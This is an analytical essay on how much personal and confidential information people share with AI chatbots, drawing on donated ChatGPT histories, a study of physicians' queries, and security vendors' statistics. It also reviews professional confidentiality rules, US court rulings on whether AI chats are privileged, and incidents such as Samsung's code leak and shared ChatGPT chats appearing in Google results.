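For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries through Prolific. Participants used the right of access in European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI, then donated them for $5 each. The histories contained about 825,000 pairs of messages and replies from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers began collecting them in July 2025, so participants had written most of their messages without knowing that anyone would study them.

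OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled personal data in the messages, from names and locations to health conditions and religious beliefs. It found some in 22% of exchanges and 35% of conversations. Business or project information came up nearly as often as health information. More than half of the conversations about drafting emails or finding a job contained personal data, as did 51% of those about health. This fits the idea that people disclose what a task requires.

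In the early months, between 60% and 70% of participants disclosed personal data. The share rose after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and eventually passed 90%. The data also became more varied, and its diversity index rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. If this is the Shannon index, which Karnam and colleagues used for topics, the change is like going from three equally common types of personal data to six.

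Karnam and colleagues suggest that people's trust in ChatGPT may have deepened, but in the Tübingen panel, stated willingness to disclose fell during part of the same period. Both trends could be real, because people can disclose more while feeling worse about it. The rise in disclosure in the donated chats also has several possible causes unrelated to trust.

### Whether trust explains the rise

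The simplest explanation is that people chatted more. A participant counts as disclosing if even one message in the period contains personal data, so each extra conversation adds another chance to be counted. If each conversation has a 35% chance of containing personal data, someone who has two in a month has a 58% chance of disclosing something. That chance rises to 73% with three conversations and 92% with six. The share of participants who disclose could therefore rise from about 65% to over 90% without any conversation becoming more revealing.

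Participants averaged about 20 conversations a month over the whole period, but heavy users raise that average, and many people probably chatted much less at first. More chatting would also make what people disclose look more varied, since someone who discloses one fact in a month can disclose only one type of information.

Labelling errors add up in the same way. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one in 20 harmless messages as containing personal data, a user who sent 60 harmless messages in a month would have a 95% chance of being counted as disclosing personal data. When the researchers checked a sample of 262 exchanges, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were 79% accurate. If accuracy here means correctly deciding whether a message contains any personal data, that is only slightly better than a program that never found any, which would be right about 78% of the time because 22% of exchanges contain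 some.

The sample also leaves out people who gave up early, because participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The study therefore can't show whether a typical beginner becomes more open.

Even for committed users, the results are grouped by date, not by how long each person had been a user. Participants had been active for just under two years on average, so many had not yet joined in the early months. The share of users disclosing personal data could therefore rise without anyone changing their behavior. This would happen if, for example, a programmer joined in early 2023 and asked only about code, and a teacher joined in 2025 and asked about her health from the first day. The change in topics fits this explanation as well as it fits growing trust. Programming's share of conversations was 52% smaller under GPT-4o than under GPT-3.5, while health's share was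 33% larger.

ChatGPT changed too, and the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after GPT-4o appeared. Following a suggestion included answering a request for more information. If a chatbot offers to adapt a diet plan and asks for the user's weight, age and medication, she may reveal facts she had not planned to mention. About 60% of the conversations in which people followed a suggestion contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which they ignored one. This gap may be partly because longer conversations give people more chances both to follow a suggestion and to disclose something.

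ChatGPT also began to write more like a human, for example by expressing feelings. The share of its messages with such features doubled from about 30% to 60%. Participants disclosed personal data in 26% of exchanges where ChatGPT wrote like this and in 20% of the others. Their own use of humanlike address, such as "you" or "please", stayed between 20% and 30%, so there is little reason to think they increasingly saw ChatGPT as a person.

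Some participants came to use the tool more as a companion, and over 35% of companion exchanges contained personal data, compared with 18% to 20% of other exchanges. But companion exchanges grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's total. At those rates, this growth would raise the overall share of exchanges with personal data by about half a percentage point.

The donated chats could support a better test of the trust explanation. Researchers could compare each participant's early and late ChatGPT conversations about the same kind of task. If people came to trust ChatGPT more, a larger share of their later requests for help with emails should contain personal data they could have left out, even when ChatGPT had not asked for it.

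### What 989 physicians asked

A second set of records comes from physicians, the kind of professional in the common account. In *Physician Use of Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Tang and colleagues analysed 106,942 queries that 989 physicians sent between August 2023 and April 2024. The physicians used a website, run by a company in Xiamen, China, that connected users to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were otherwise hard to reach from China. The company invited them from a large online medical community and gave them free access. They consented to the collection of their data, so unlike the people who donated old chats, they knew in advance that their queries would be collected and may have been more careful.

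At first, about 60% of the physicians' queries concerned health care, including medical research and administration. The rest were mostly general writing tasks and casual requests, such as recipes and poems. The health care share rose to about 78% within the first 15% of each physician's queries, then levelled off. Qiu and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust.

The health care share of queries rose over the first 15% of use, or about 16 of the 108 queries the average physician sent. That is far too few to teach anyone much about data safety, and many people probably tried the tool on something harmless before they used it for work. The share then stayed about the same for the remaining 85% of queries, whereas we might expect it to keep rising if trust were still growing.

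Most of the health care queries also had little to do with patient care. Research tasks, mainly editing, translation and data analysis, made up 60% of all queries, and clinical questions 12%. Many of the clinical questions, such as whether pregnant women can take the antibiotic azithromycin, needed no patient details. Qiu and colleagues think physicians may have asked few clinical questions because they were wary of sharing patient information, typing in a full history takes too long, or the models handled complex cases poorly. Convenience seems to have mattered, since 26% of queries from phones were clinical, compared with 11% of those from computers.

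Only 2.68% of queries, about three per physician, contained sensitive information. The researchers' software looked for identifiers listed in the US health privacy rule. It found 958 queries with people's names but only 13 with medical numbers. Of the 460 queries with account names, 435 concerned data analysis or software, probably because users had copied file paths containing their own usernames. Many of the identifiers therefore had nothing to do with patients.

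The software could also miss sensitive text, such as a case history that identifies a patient without naming her. It would not flag unpublished research either, although medical editing and translation made up 42% of all queries. One physician asked for a translation of a sentence stating the aim of a study on root canal infections, apparently from a draft paper. A researcher might consider such a draft as confidential as a patient's file.

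Qiu and colleagues report how topics changed as physicians gained experience, but not whether sensitive queries became more frequent, as the common account predicts they would. Their sample may also differ from the physicians people usually have in mind. About 46% were under 25, so many were probably students or early in their careers. The models were also much weaker than today's, so physicians had less reason to enter a full patient history.

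### What security companies measure

The largest records belong to companies that sell software for monitoring or blocking what employees send to AI tools. Cyberhaven, Harmonic Security, LayerX and Zscaler all publish figures from their customers' systems, and all benefit if the figures alarm potential buyers. Their customers chose to buy this software, so they may handle more sensitive data than other companies, or have more careful employees. The counts are still useful because they come from logs, but their meaning depends heavily on what each company counted.

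Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) reports that 39.7% of AI interactions at 222 companies in 2025 involved sensitive data. For the same year, Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) reports 579,113 sensitive instances in about 22.5 million prompts and file uploads, or 2.6%, about one-fifteenth of Cyberhaven's figure.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sensitive material. Cyberhaven counts whatever each customer marks as sensitive, and excludes only customers that mark everything. If a company marks all its sales records, an employee who pastes in last year's price list adds to the total. Harmonic Security sorts what it detects into types of data, mainly program code, legal text, merger plans and financial projections.

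The companies also calculate their rates from different totals. Harmonic's total includes 4.1 million prompts to translation tools and 2.1 million to design tools such as Canva, and these prompts rarely contained anything sensitive. Without them, its rate would be about 3.5%. The rate for ChatGPT was even higher, at about 4.2%, based on the shares reported in SecurityBrief US's *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* (2026).

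Neither figure measures wrongdoing. Harmonic Security calls every sensitive instance an exposure, even if the employer has approved the tool and has a contract for it. Harvey, which law firms buy so that their lawyers can enter legal material, is one of the six tools with the most exposures, and Harmonic notes that approved legal data there could be fine. Harmonic traced 98,034 instances, 17% of the total, to free personal accounts with five major providers. These are only 0.4% of all prompts and uploads, but they are more worrying than the rest because consumer terms apply.

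Even users can find it hard to tell which type of account they are using. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, which Akamai has bought. In that data, 14.4% of conversations in which employees logged in with a work email address ran on a personal subscription. A physician who signs in with her hospital address could easily assume that the hospital's contract covers her when it doesn't.

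### What LayerX's 77% counts

LayerX did not find that 77% of employees were leaking company data through ChatGPT, although several outlets reported this in October 2025. The claim appeared in the headlines of Underhill (2025), *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, and People Matters, *77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT*. An AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), also refers to 77% of employees pasting sensitive data.

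The confusion arose because LayerX published two reports with similar titles in 2025, each with a different 77% figure. The earlier one, *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025), reports that ChatGPT receives 77% of visits to online language models. The later one, *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025), reports that 77% of people paste data into AI tools, counting any data, sensitive or not. Underhill and People Matters both name the later report but explain the 77% with the earlier report's figure for visits to ChatGPT.

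LayerX described the later 77% as a share of employees, but it also found that only 45% of employees use AI tools. The 77% must therefore refer to those users, which is how TechRadar's *Watch out* presents it. LayerX also reported that 22% pasted personal or payment card data. Its wording leaves unclear whether this means 22% of AI users or 22% of those who paste, but either way the share is much lower than the one in the headlines.

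| Group | Share of all employees |
|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 45% |
| Paste anything into them | 35% |
| Paste personal or payment card data | 8% to 10% |

The last figure leaves out confidential contracts, source code and business plans, so the share who paste something sensitive is probably higher.

Most of the apparent growth in use between the two reports could come from counting over a longer period. The earlier report found that 14.5% of employees used AI tools in a given week. The later one found that 45% used them, but LayerX does not specify over what period. In Akamai's 2026 figures, the share of employees who used AI was 18% over a week, 30% over a month and 41% over a quarter.

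### The reported rise of 93%

Zscaler (2026) announced in January that the amount of data its customers sent to AI applications, whether sensitive or not, had risen by 93% in 2025. The largest share of this data went to Grammarly, a writing assistant that checks ordinary emails and documents. In June, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reported the same figure as a rise in the amount of sensitive data employees uploaded to AI tools.

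The number of AI transactions that Zscaler recorded from employees and their software also rose, by 83%, so the data per transaction grew only about 5% (1.93 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 1.05). An earlier Infosecurity Magazine article, *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%*, gives the growth in use as 91%, a figure that Zscaler corrected in February. With that figure, the data per transaction would hardly have grown.

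Zscaler has a better measure of sensitive data, the number of times its software detected text that broke a customer's rules. ChatGPT accounted for 410 million such violations, up 99% according to Palmer. If ChatGPT use grew as fast as AI use overall, violations per transaction rose by only about 9%. Customers may also have added rules during the year, which would raise the count even if employees behaved the same. The software may have blocked many of these attempts, so the count is evidence of what employees tried to share, not of what reached OpenAI.

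Zscaler recorded 115 billion ChatGPT transactions in all of 2025, but its full report dates the data on the 410 million violations to June through December (Zscaler, 2026). If use was spread evenly over the year, the violation rate for those seven months would be about 0.6%, rather than the 0.36% found by dividing the violations by the full year's transactions.

### How denominators create contradictions

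Much of the disagreement between these figures arises because they are percentages of different things. Suppose an employee sends 20 prompts in a week, pastes text into two of them, and includes a client's bank details in one of the pastes. Sensitive data then appears in 5% of her prompts and 50% of her pastes. If every employee did the same, 100% of employees would have shared something sensitive. A company could publish the 5% figure to reassure people or the 100% figure to sell monitoring software.

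We can use the same reasoning to convert Harmonic's rate for prompts into a rate for people. If each prompt has a 2.6% chance of being sensitive, regardless of who sends it and what she sent before, the chance that someone has shared something sensitive after n prompts is:

1 − 0.974ⁿ

| Prompts sent | Chance of at least one sensitive prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 27 | 51% |
| 100 | 93% |
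| 200 | 99.5% |

At that rate, about 93% of people who send 100 prompts would have shared something sensitive. A low rate per prompt is therefore compatible with high rates of self-reported sharing, such as the 43% in the National Cybersecurity Alliance's survey. On these assumptions, about 21 prompts per person would be enough to reach 43%.

However, the assumption that prompts are independent is unrealistic. A lawyer who reviews contracts all day has far more reason to enter sensitive text than a designer who asks for slogans, and someone who has pasted in a confidential contract will often ask more questions about it. If 100 employees send 100 prompts each and 260 of those prompts are sensitive, a random scattering would mean that about 93 employees sent at least one. The same 260 could also come from just ten lawyers who sent 26 each, or from as few as three people.

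Actual use is concentrated among heavy users, though probably less than in that extreme case. Akamai reports that half of users had 12 or fewer AI conversations, while the top 5% had at least 144. It also describes heavy users as more likely to upload files and submit sensitive data. The share of people who have shared something sensitive is therefore probably well below what the formula gives for a user with an average number of prompts.

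Changes in the denominator can also hide a trend or create one. In Harmonic's data, the share of prompts that contained sensitive data fell from 8.5% in 2024 (Security Boulevard, *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data*, 2025) to 4.37% in the second quarter of 2025 (Harmonic Security, *GenAI Data Exposure*, 2025). The figure for 2025 as a whole was 2.6%, but it also includes file uploads. Over part of this period, the share of uploaded files that contained sensitive data rose from 22% to 26.4% (Harmonic Security, *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data*). Employees may have moved their sensitive work from pasted text to files, or Harmonic may have added customers and tools with more harmless prompts.

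The rate of sensitive prompts can fall without people sharing less, because they may send more prompts. An employee who sent 100 prompts at the 2024 rate would have shared sensitive data 8.5 times. At the 2025 rate, she would need about 327 prompts to share it as often, which a daily user could easily send. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) describes exponential growth in the amount of data people share, but Harmonic's analysis for 2025 contains no comparison with the previous year to support this.

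Cyberhaven's rate, by contrast, has risen. In its *2025 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2025), sensitive material made up 34.8% of the corporate data that employees put into AI tools, up from 27.4% a year earlier and 10.7% two years earlier. This is the best evidence in the vendors' figures that employees are becoming less cautious, but it could also mean that customers began to mark more of their data as sensitive, or that employers approved AI tools for more sensitive work. The 39.7% in the next report does not clearly continue the trend, because it is a share of interactions, not data. The sample also seems to have changed, from 7 million workers in Cyberhaven's *Majority of Corporate AI Tools Present Critical Data Security Risks* (2025) to hundreds of thousands.

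More recent data suggests that existing users are using AI chat tools more. According to a six-month update to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), employees' uploads, downloads and copy-paste actions involving these tools rose by 80% between June 2025 and June 2026. The share of employees using them grew much more slowly, from 34.2% in December 2025 to 37.7% in June 2026. If the sensitive share of these actions stayed the same, employees moved 80% more sensitive data without becoming less careful about each piece. New customers may account for some of the growth, since Cyberhaven gives totals for its whole customer base.

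A hospital that wants to protect its patients' data needs to know how common sharing is and whether a few physicians do most of it. If three physicians send nearly all the sensitive prompts, the hospital can talk to them and find out which task they need help with. If 93 out of 100 have each sent a few, it would probably do better to give everyone a tool under a contract that covers patient data.

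## What professional rules and courts say about confidential material

A contract that covers patient data matters because the physician owes confidentiality to the patient. She may risk her own secrets because a tool feels safe, but that feeling doesn't permit her to share a patient's file. Neither does having used the tool for a long time without trouble. If a rule forbids the disclosure, she breaks it when she sends the text, even if nobody ever reads it.

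### Lawyers

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model rules. Rule 1.6 protects all information relating to a client's case, whatever its source and whether or not the client considers it secret. In July 2024 the association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how the rule applies to generative AI.

Before entering client information into an AI tool, a lawyer has to assess who else might see it. That includes colleagues, because a firm's own tool could learn from one client's documents and reproduce them for a lawyer who acts for a competitor. She should read the tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who has. Most of the German interviewees did not know about ChatGPT's training setting, and a lawyer who did not know about it could not make this assessment.

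If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer also needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in her engagement letter is not enough. She has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what she would disclose, how others could use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit. She doesn't need this consent to ask general questions that reveal nothing about the case.

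A lawyer therefore breaches her duty if she pastes a client's draft contract, without asking the client, into a consumer account that allows training. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide whom to discipline. Later guidance covers newer tools. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6, for instance, advises lawyers to get a client's consent before using AI to record and summarise their calls.

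### Physicians

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, a hospital may let an outside company handle identifiable patient information only if the company signs a business associate agreement. In this contract, the company accepts limits on how it uses the information, promises to protect it and report breaches, binds its subcontractors to the same terms, and agrees to return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible. An enterprise account without these terms does not satisfy HIPAA.

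A physician who pastes an identifiable patient file into a personal account breaks the rule even if the provider handles the text properly. Her hospital must then presume a breach and notify the patient within 60 days, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

HIPAA doesn't apply to text that the hospital has properly de-identified. One way to de-identify text is to have an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. The other is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided the hospital knows of no way to identify the patient from the rest. These identifiers include the day of admission and any address more specific than the state, except the first digits of some ZIP codes. The physician who removed only a name and a date of birth from her referral letter would not meet this second standard if the letter still gave the day her patient entered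 the hospital.

European data protection law gives health data extra protection. A hospital needs a legal ground for using it, such as providing care, and a contract with any company that processes it on the hospital's behalf. The company may act only on the hospital's instructions. A physician's personal account with an AI tool comes with no such contract, and the provider may use the text for its own purposes, such as training its models. Further conditions apply if the data leaves Europe. National law can add penalties, and in Germany a physician who reveals a patient's secret without authority commits a crime.

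Replacing a patient's name with a code doesn't free the hospital from these rules, because the hospital can still link the code to the patient. The European Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. That could help a hospital that sends an AI provider a table of blood pressures, but it would help much less with a free-text history of a rare disease, because the details could identify the patient.

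### Researchers and journalists

Researchers face the strictest bans when they review other people's unpublished work. Since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. The US National Science Foundation forbids its reviewers to upload any part of a proposal to a tool the agency has not approved. The publisher Elsevier tells reviewers not to upload a manuscript or their own report on it to an AI tool, even to improve the wording.

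Removing the authors' names would not solve the problem, because the idea itself is confidential until publication. The International Conference on Machine Learning was more permissive in 2026. If a paper's authors agreed, reviewers could use AI tools that did not train on submissions and kept them only for a limited time.

The bans protect authors from reviewers, so they don't stop a researcher from uploading her own draft. She may still need her co-authors' agreement, and if the draft contains data about participants, the terms of their consent also limit what she can upload.

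Journalists are not licensed, and most of their rules on AI come from their employers. The Associated Press, for example, urged its staff in 2023 not to put confidential or sensitive information into AI tools. A journalist's duty of confidentiality comes from her promise to a source. If she breaks that promise, the source may lose a job or face prosecution. The US Supreme Court decided in 1991 that a source can sue over a broken promise of confidentiality.

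The law also protects journalists who refuse to name a source, though unevenly. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1996 that a state needs an overriding public interest to force disclosure. Most US states have shield laws, but the Supreme Court refused in 1972 to recognise a constitutional right for reporters to withhold sources from a grand jury.

Investigators can sometimes avoid this fight by getting the records from another company. In 2013 the Associated Press learned that the US Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of its phone records. A chatbot provider that holds an interview transcript is in much the same position as the phone company, but it has the source's words, not just a list of calls.

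### Whether chats with a public chatbot are privileged

Courts have recently begun to decide whether someone can keep AI chats from an opponent or a prosecutor. US law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. Work product protection covers material prepared for litigation. A client usually loses the privilege by sharing the communication with an outsider, but loses work product protection only by sharing the material with an opponent or making it much more likely that the opponent will get it.

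The best-known ruling concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on possible defenses. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he entered information he had received from them and later gave them the results. When he was arrested in November 2025, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

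In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected reports Heppner had made with Claude. He considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat the claim of privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had sought legal advice, but concluded that he had not sought it from Claude, which disclaims giving any. He also held that sharing the reports with a lawyer afterwards could not make them privileged.

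Heppner lost any privilege over the information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The reports were not work product either, because his lawyers had not requested them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

The ruling depended on what Anthropic's policy allowed, not on whether anyone at the company had read the reports or how safe Heppner had felt. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI made a similar argument in its own defence in August 2026, saying that a user had consented to terms that let it disclose her prompts to third parties.

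Other courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a Michigan judge in *Warner v. Gilbarco* refused to make a woman without a lawyer hand over her AI materials. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that the judge called AI programs "tools, not persons". He reasoned that if uploading text waived protection, almost no document drafted with modern software would be protected.

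Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, in which a man sued his former employer without a lawyer. The judge noted that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people with Gmail accounts have not given up all privacy. The judge also cited research showing that chatbots encourage people to reveal more than search engines do, and considered it reasonable for users to expect some privacy because the tools simulate empathy and foster trust.

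Here a user's comfort with an AI tool carried legal weight only for his own preparations, not for the employer's confidential documents. The plaintiff had apparently already put some of those documents into an AI tool, and the judge ordered him to name the tool. The judge also barred both sides from entering such documents into any AI tool without strict contractual safeguards, whatever the tool's "apparent trustworthiness".

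Two state courts followed in June 2026. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes *Tate v. Legacy*, a commercial dispute in which a Texas judge protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company's side. The judge still ordered that side to hand over pages that were not really work product and to list every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. A day later, in *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a New York defendant's prompts, uploads and replies. Fischer's brief reasoning mostly quoted *Morgan* and left open a later order for the records.

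Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the outlier and attribute the conflict mostly to different facts. Heppner faced criminal charges and bypassed his lawyers, while three of the four other litigants had no lawyer. Those facts explain much of the difference but not all of it, because the party in *Tate* did have lawyers, and Rakoff also rejected the reasoning of an earlier civil case in his district that had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. The judges disagree about whether work product protection exists to protect lawyers' thinking or anyone preparing a case, and higher courts may have to settle that.

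There is no such conflict on attorney-client privilege, because the other four rulings all concern work product. Commentators disagree about whether Rakoff was right. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on privilege on the grounds that a chatbot replies like another party to the conversation, so confiding in it resembles telling an outsider. Critics compare the chatbot to a word processor that stores its files online. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged, and that recognised privileges rest on "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who is subject to discipline. The Gmail comparison is a good reply on confidentiality, but it doesn't address his first objection, that Heppner was not communicating with his lawyer.

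*Heppner* also leaves open the possibility that lawyers' own use of AI could be protected. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant helping a lawyer can. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) discusses *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which OpenAI asked for all the prompts its opponents had used to test ChatGPT, and the court protected that testing. Expert witnesses may get less protection. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a judge recently held that the prompts an expert's team had used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions, and the rules require parties to disclose that basis. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

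Courts can order the release of chats even when the AI provider objects. In lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI tried to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack confidential, but a federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

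### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

People with no connection to a lawsuit can also lose control of their chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles. It and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their work, and argued that people who had used it to read paywalled articles might delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

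The order covered free, Plus and Pro accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and API customers without zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan or API customers with zero retention. A lawyer at a small firm could therefore have deleted a client's chat from a paid Team account in June and assumed it would be gone within 30 days, while OpenAI kept it for the court case.

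OpenAI objected to the order and lost. The order ended through an agreement with the publishers, which Wang approved on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep chats that users deleted after 26 September, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case.

Zero retention protected customers better than a promise of deletion did, because it left no stored text to preserve. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) summarises the courts' approach as "preserve broadly first, negotiate smartly later" and advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A court could then preserve the evidence it needs without keeping so many chats from people unconnected to the case.

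The publishers also won access to a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. Judge Sidney Stein acknowledged that users had "sincere" privacy interests but, according to the National Law Review, considered them sufficiently protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could use the logs. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had submitted their words voluntarily. In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited this litigation to argue that users lack substantial privacy interests in such chats, a harsher reading than Stein's language suggests.

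The sample came from tens of billions of logs, so each log had at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. Someone with 500 conversations in those logs could still have had up to a 39% chance that at least one was selected (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

### Permitted routes and what they leave exposed

A professional who wants to use AI on confidential material has five main options, which she can combine.

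| Route | What it can achieve | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise contract | Limits training, storage and disclosure, and can meet HIPAA or European requirements | Text that the provider still holds, including flagged chats, and text that the employer can export |
| Zero retention | Leaves the provider little to hand over later | Text during processing, content under any exception, and the user's own copies |
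| Local model | Keeps text on the organisation's own computers | Those computers, if someone steals, hacks or searches them |
| Client or patient consent | Can make a disclosure permissible | The text itself, and other people mentioned in it |
| Redaction | Can take text outside some rules | Any remaining detail that identifies someone or gives away the substance |

The order in *Morgan* shows what a court may expect from a contract. The provider must not store or use the text to train or improve its model. It may pass the text on only where the service requires it, and only to companies bound by equally strict terms. It must also delete confidential material on request, and the party using the tool must keep written proof of these terms. An enterprise account does not automatically meet them. Anthropic's standard business terms, for example, allow the company to keep flagged chats for up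 to two years, so a firm would need to check whether it could still get a document deleted on request.

Other courts have set limits based on the type of tool. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes an order that covered all the material the parties exchanged, including material not marked confidential. It permitted secure "closed-loop" tools, which keep the data within a controlled system.

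A contract may not secure privilege either. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let employees ask legal questions without a lawyer. It recommends that companies set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and have the lawyers oversee the chatbots' use.

The FBI found Heppner's reports in his own possession, so neither zero retention nor a local model would have kept the reports from them. A local model would have weakened the argument that he had shared the reports with Anthropic, but they still would not have been communications with a lawyer. A local model offers much more protection to a journalist whose main fear is a secret demand to an outside company, provided the software doesn't send text elsewhere to search the web or back up files.

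Consent also has limits. If a client lets her lawyer use a consumer chatbot, that resolves much of the ethical problem, but an opponent might still argue that sharing the text with the provider waived privilege. A patient can allow his psychiatrist to disclose his history, but he cannot consent on behalf of his wife, whose affair appears in the notes. European law also requires consent to be freely given, and a patient may find it hard to refuse a doctor he depends on.

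Lawyers can redact a case by turning it into a hypothetical. The American Bar Association's rules allow this if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. A lawyer can meet that standard when asking how courts treat late deliveries, but probably not when asking about a client's bargaining position in a well-known dispute.

### The case for sharing

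Refusing to use AI can also harm the person whom confidentiality protects. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association accepted that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. If a lawyer spends ten hours searching documents that an approved tool could search in one, the lawyer either charges the client more or has less time for the rest of the case.

People who cannot afford a lawyer may have to choose between AI and no help. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, criticise Rakoff's ruling for threatening the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would lose privilege too. Without a translator, a defendant who doesn't share a language with his lawyer may be unable to speak to her freely.

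Judge Dominguez Braswell recognised that the restrictions in *Morgan* would disadvantage people without lawyers, because suitable enterprise accounts may be too expensive or available only to organisations. The judge imposed them anyway because the confidential information belonged to the other side, but left the plaintiff free to use AI for everything else. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* adds that wider use of AI can improve access to the courts for people without lawyers, but can also create new burdens for the courts and the other parties.

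In medicine, the argument for using the tool is strongest when the patient benefits. In the earlier example, the physician saved half an hour, but pasting in the file had an expected cost of €40, mostly to the patient. If the tool instead lowered the physician's chance of missing a dangerous drug combination by 1 in 200, and such a mistake would cost the patient €50,000, the patient would gain €250 on average. On these invented numbers, the patient would be better off if the physician used the tool.

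But that comparison assumes the physician must either paste the whole file into a consumer account or do without AI. If she can get the same warning by entering only the drugs and their doses, or by using a suitable tool the hospital has under contract, the patient gains nothing from her putting his name and history into a consumer account. If neither option is available and the details matter, she can explain the risk and ask for the patient's consent, but that consent must meet the legal requirements, and her hospital's rules may still forbid the upload. A hospital that bans consumer chatbots without providing an alternative therefore protects its patients' data but makes their care somewhat worse, and gives a conscientious physician a reason to break the ban.

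## What happened to sensitive material in known incidents

In March 2023, before Samsung banned ChatGPT, its semiconductor division began letting staff use it, with a warning not to enter confidential information. Economist Korea reported that three employees entered confidential information within about three weeks. One pasted in faulty source code from a program that handles measurement data and asked for a fix. Another submitted code for spotting defective equipment and asked how to improve it. A third transcribed a recording of a meeting and had ChatGPT write the minutes.

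Samsung had just approved ChatGPT, which may have made it seem safe to the employees, and it could not have done any of the three tasks they gave it without the confidential text. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, which stops someone from pasting in a whole program but not a short secret. In May, Bloomberg reported that the company had banned generative AI tools on its devices, partly because data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete.

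Samsung lost control of the code because it went to OpenAI, whose consumer terms allowed training on it. But nobody has shown that ChatGPT reproduced the code for another user or that a competitor obtained it.

### Shared chats in Google's results

In 2025, private ChatGPT conversations became public through a feature that worked as OpenAI had designed it. Users who created a link to share a conversation could tick a box to make it "discoverable", and smaller text explained that it could then appear in web searches. In July, Fast Company found about 4,500 such conversations through Google, some with intimate details about health and relationships. The investigator Henk van Ess found another in which someone who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company asked how to get the lowest price from an Indigenous community that the company planned to displace.

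Someone who sends a link to one colleague probably isn't thinking about Google. The box may also have made publication seem like the expected choice, as similar boxes may have done in Brandimarte and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI withdrew the option within a day or so of the report, saying that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and worked with search engines to remove the results. By then others had made copies, and 404 Media reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 conversations.

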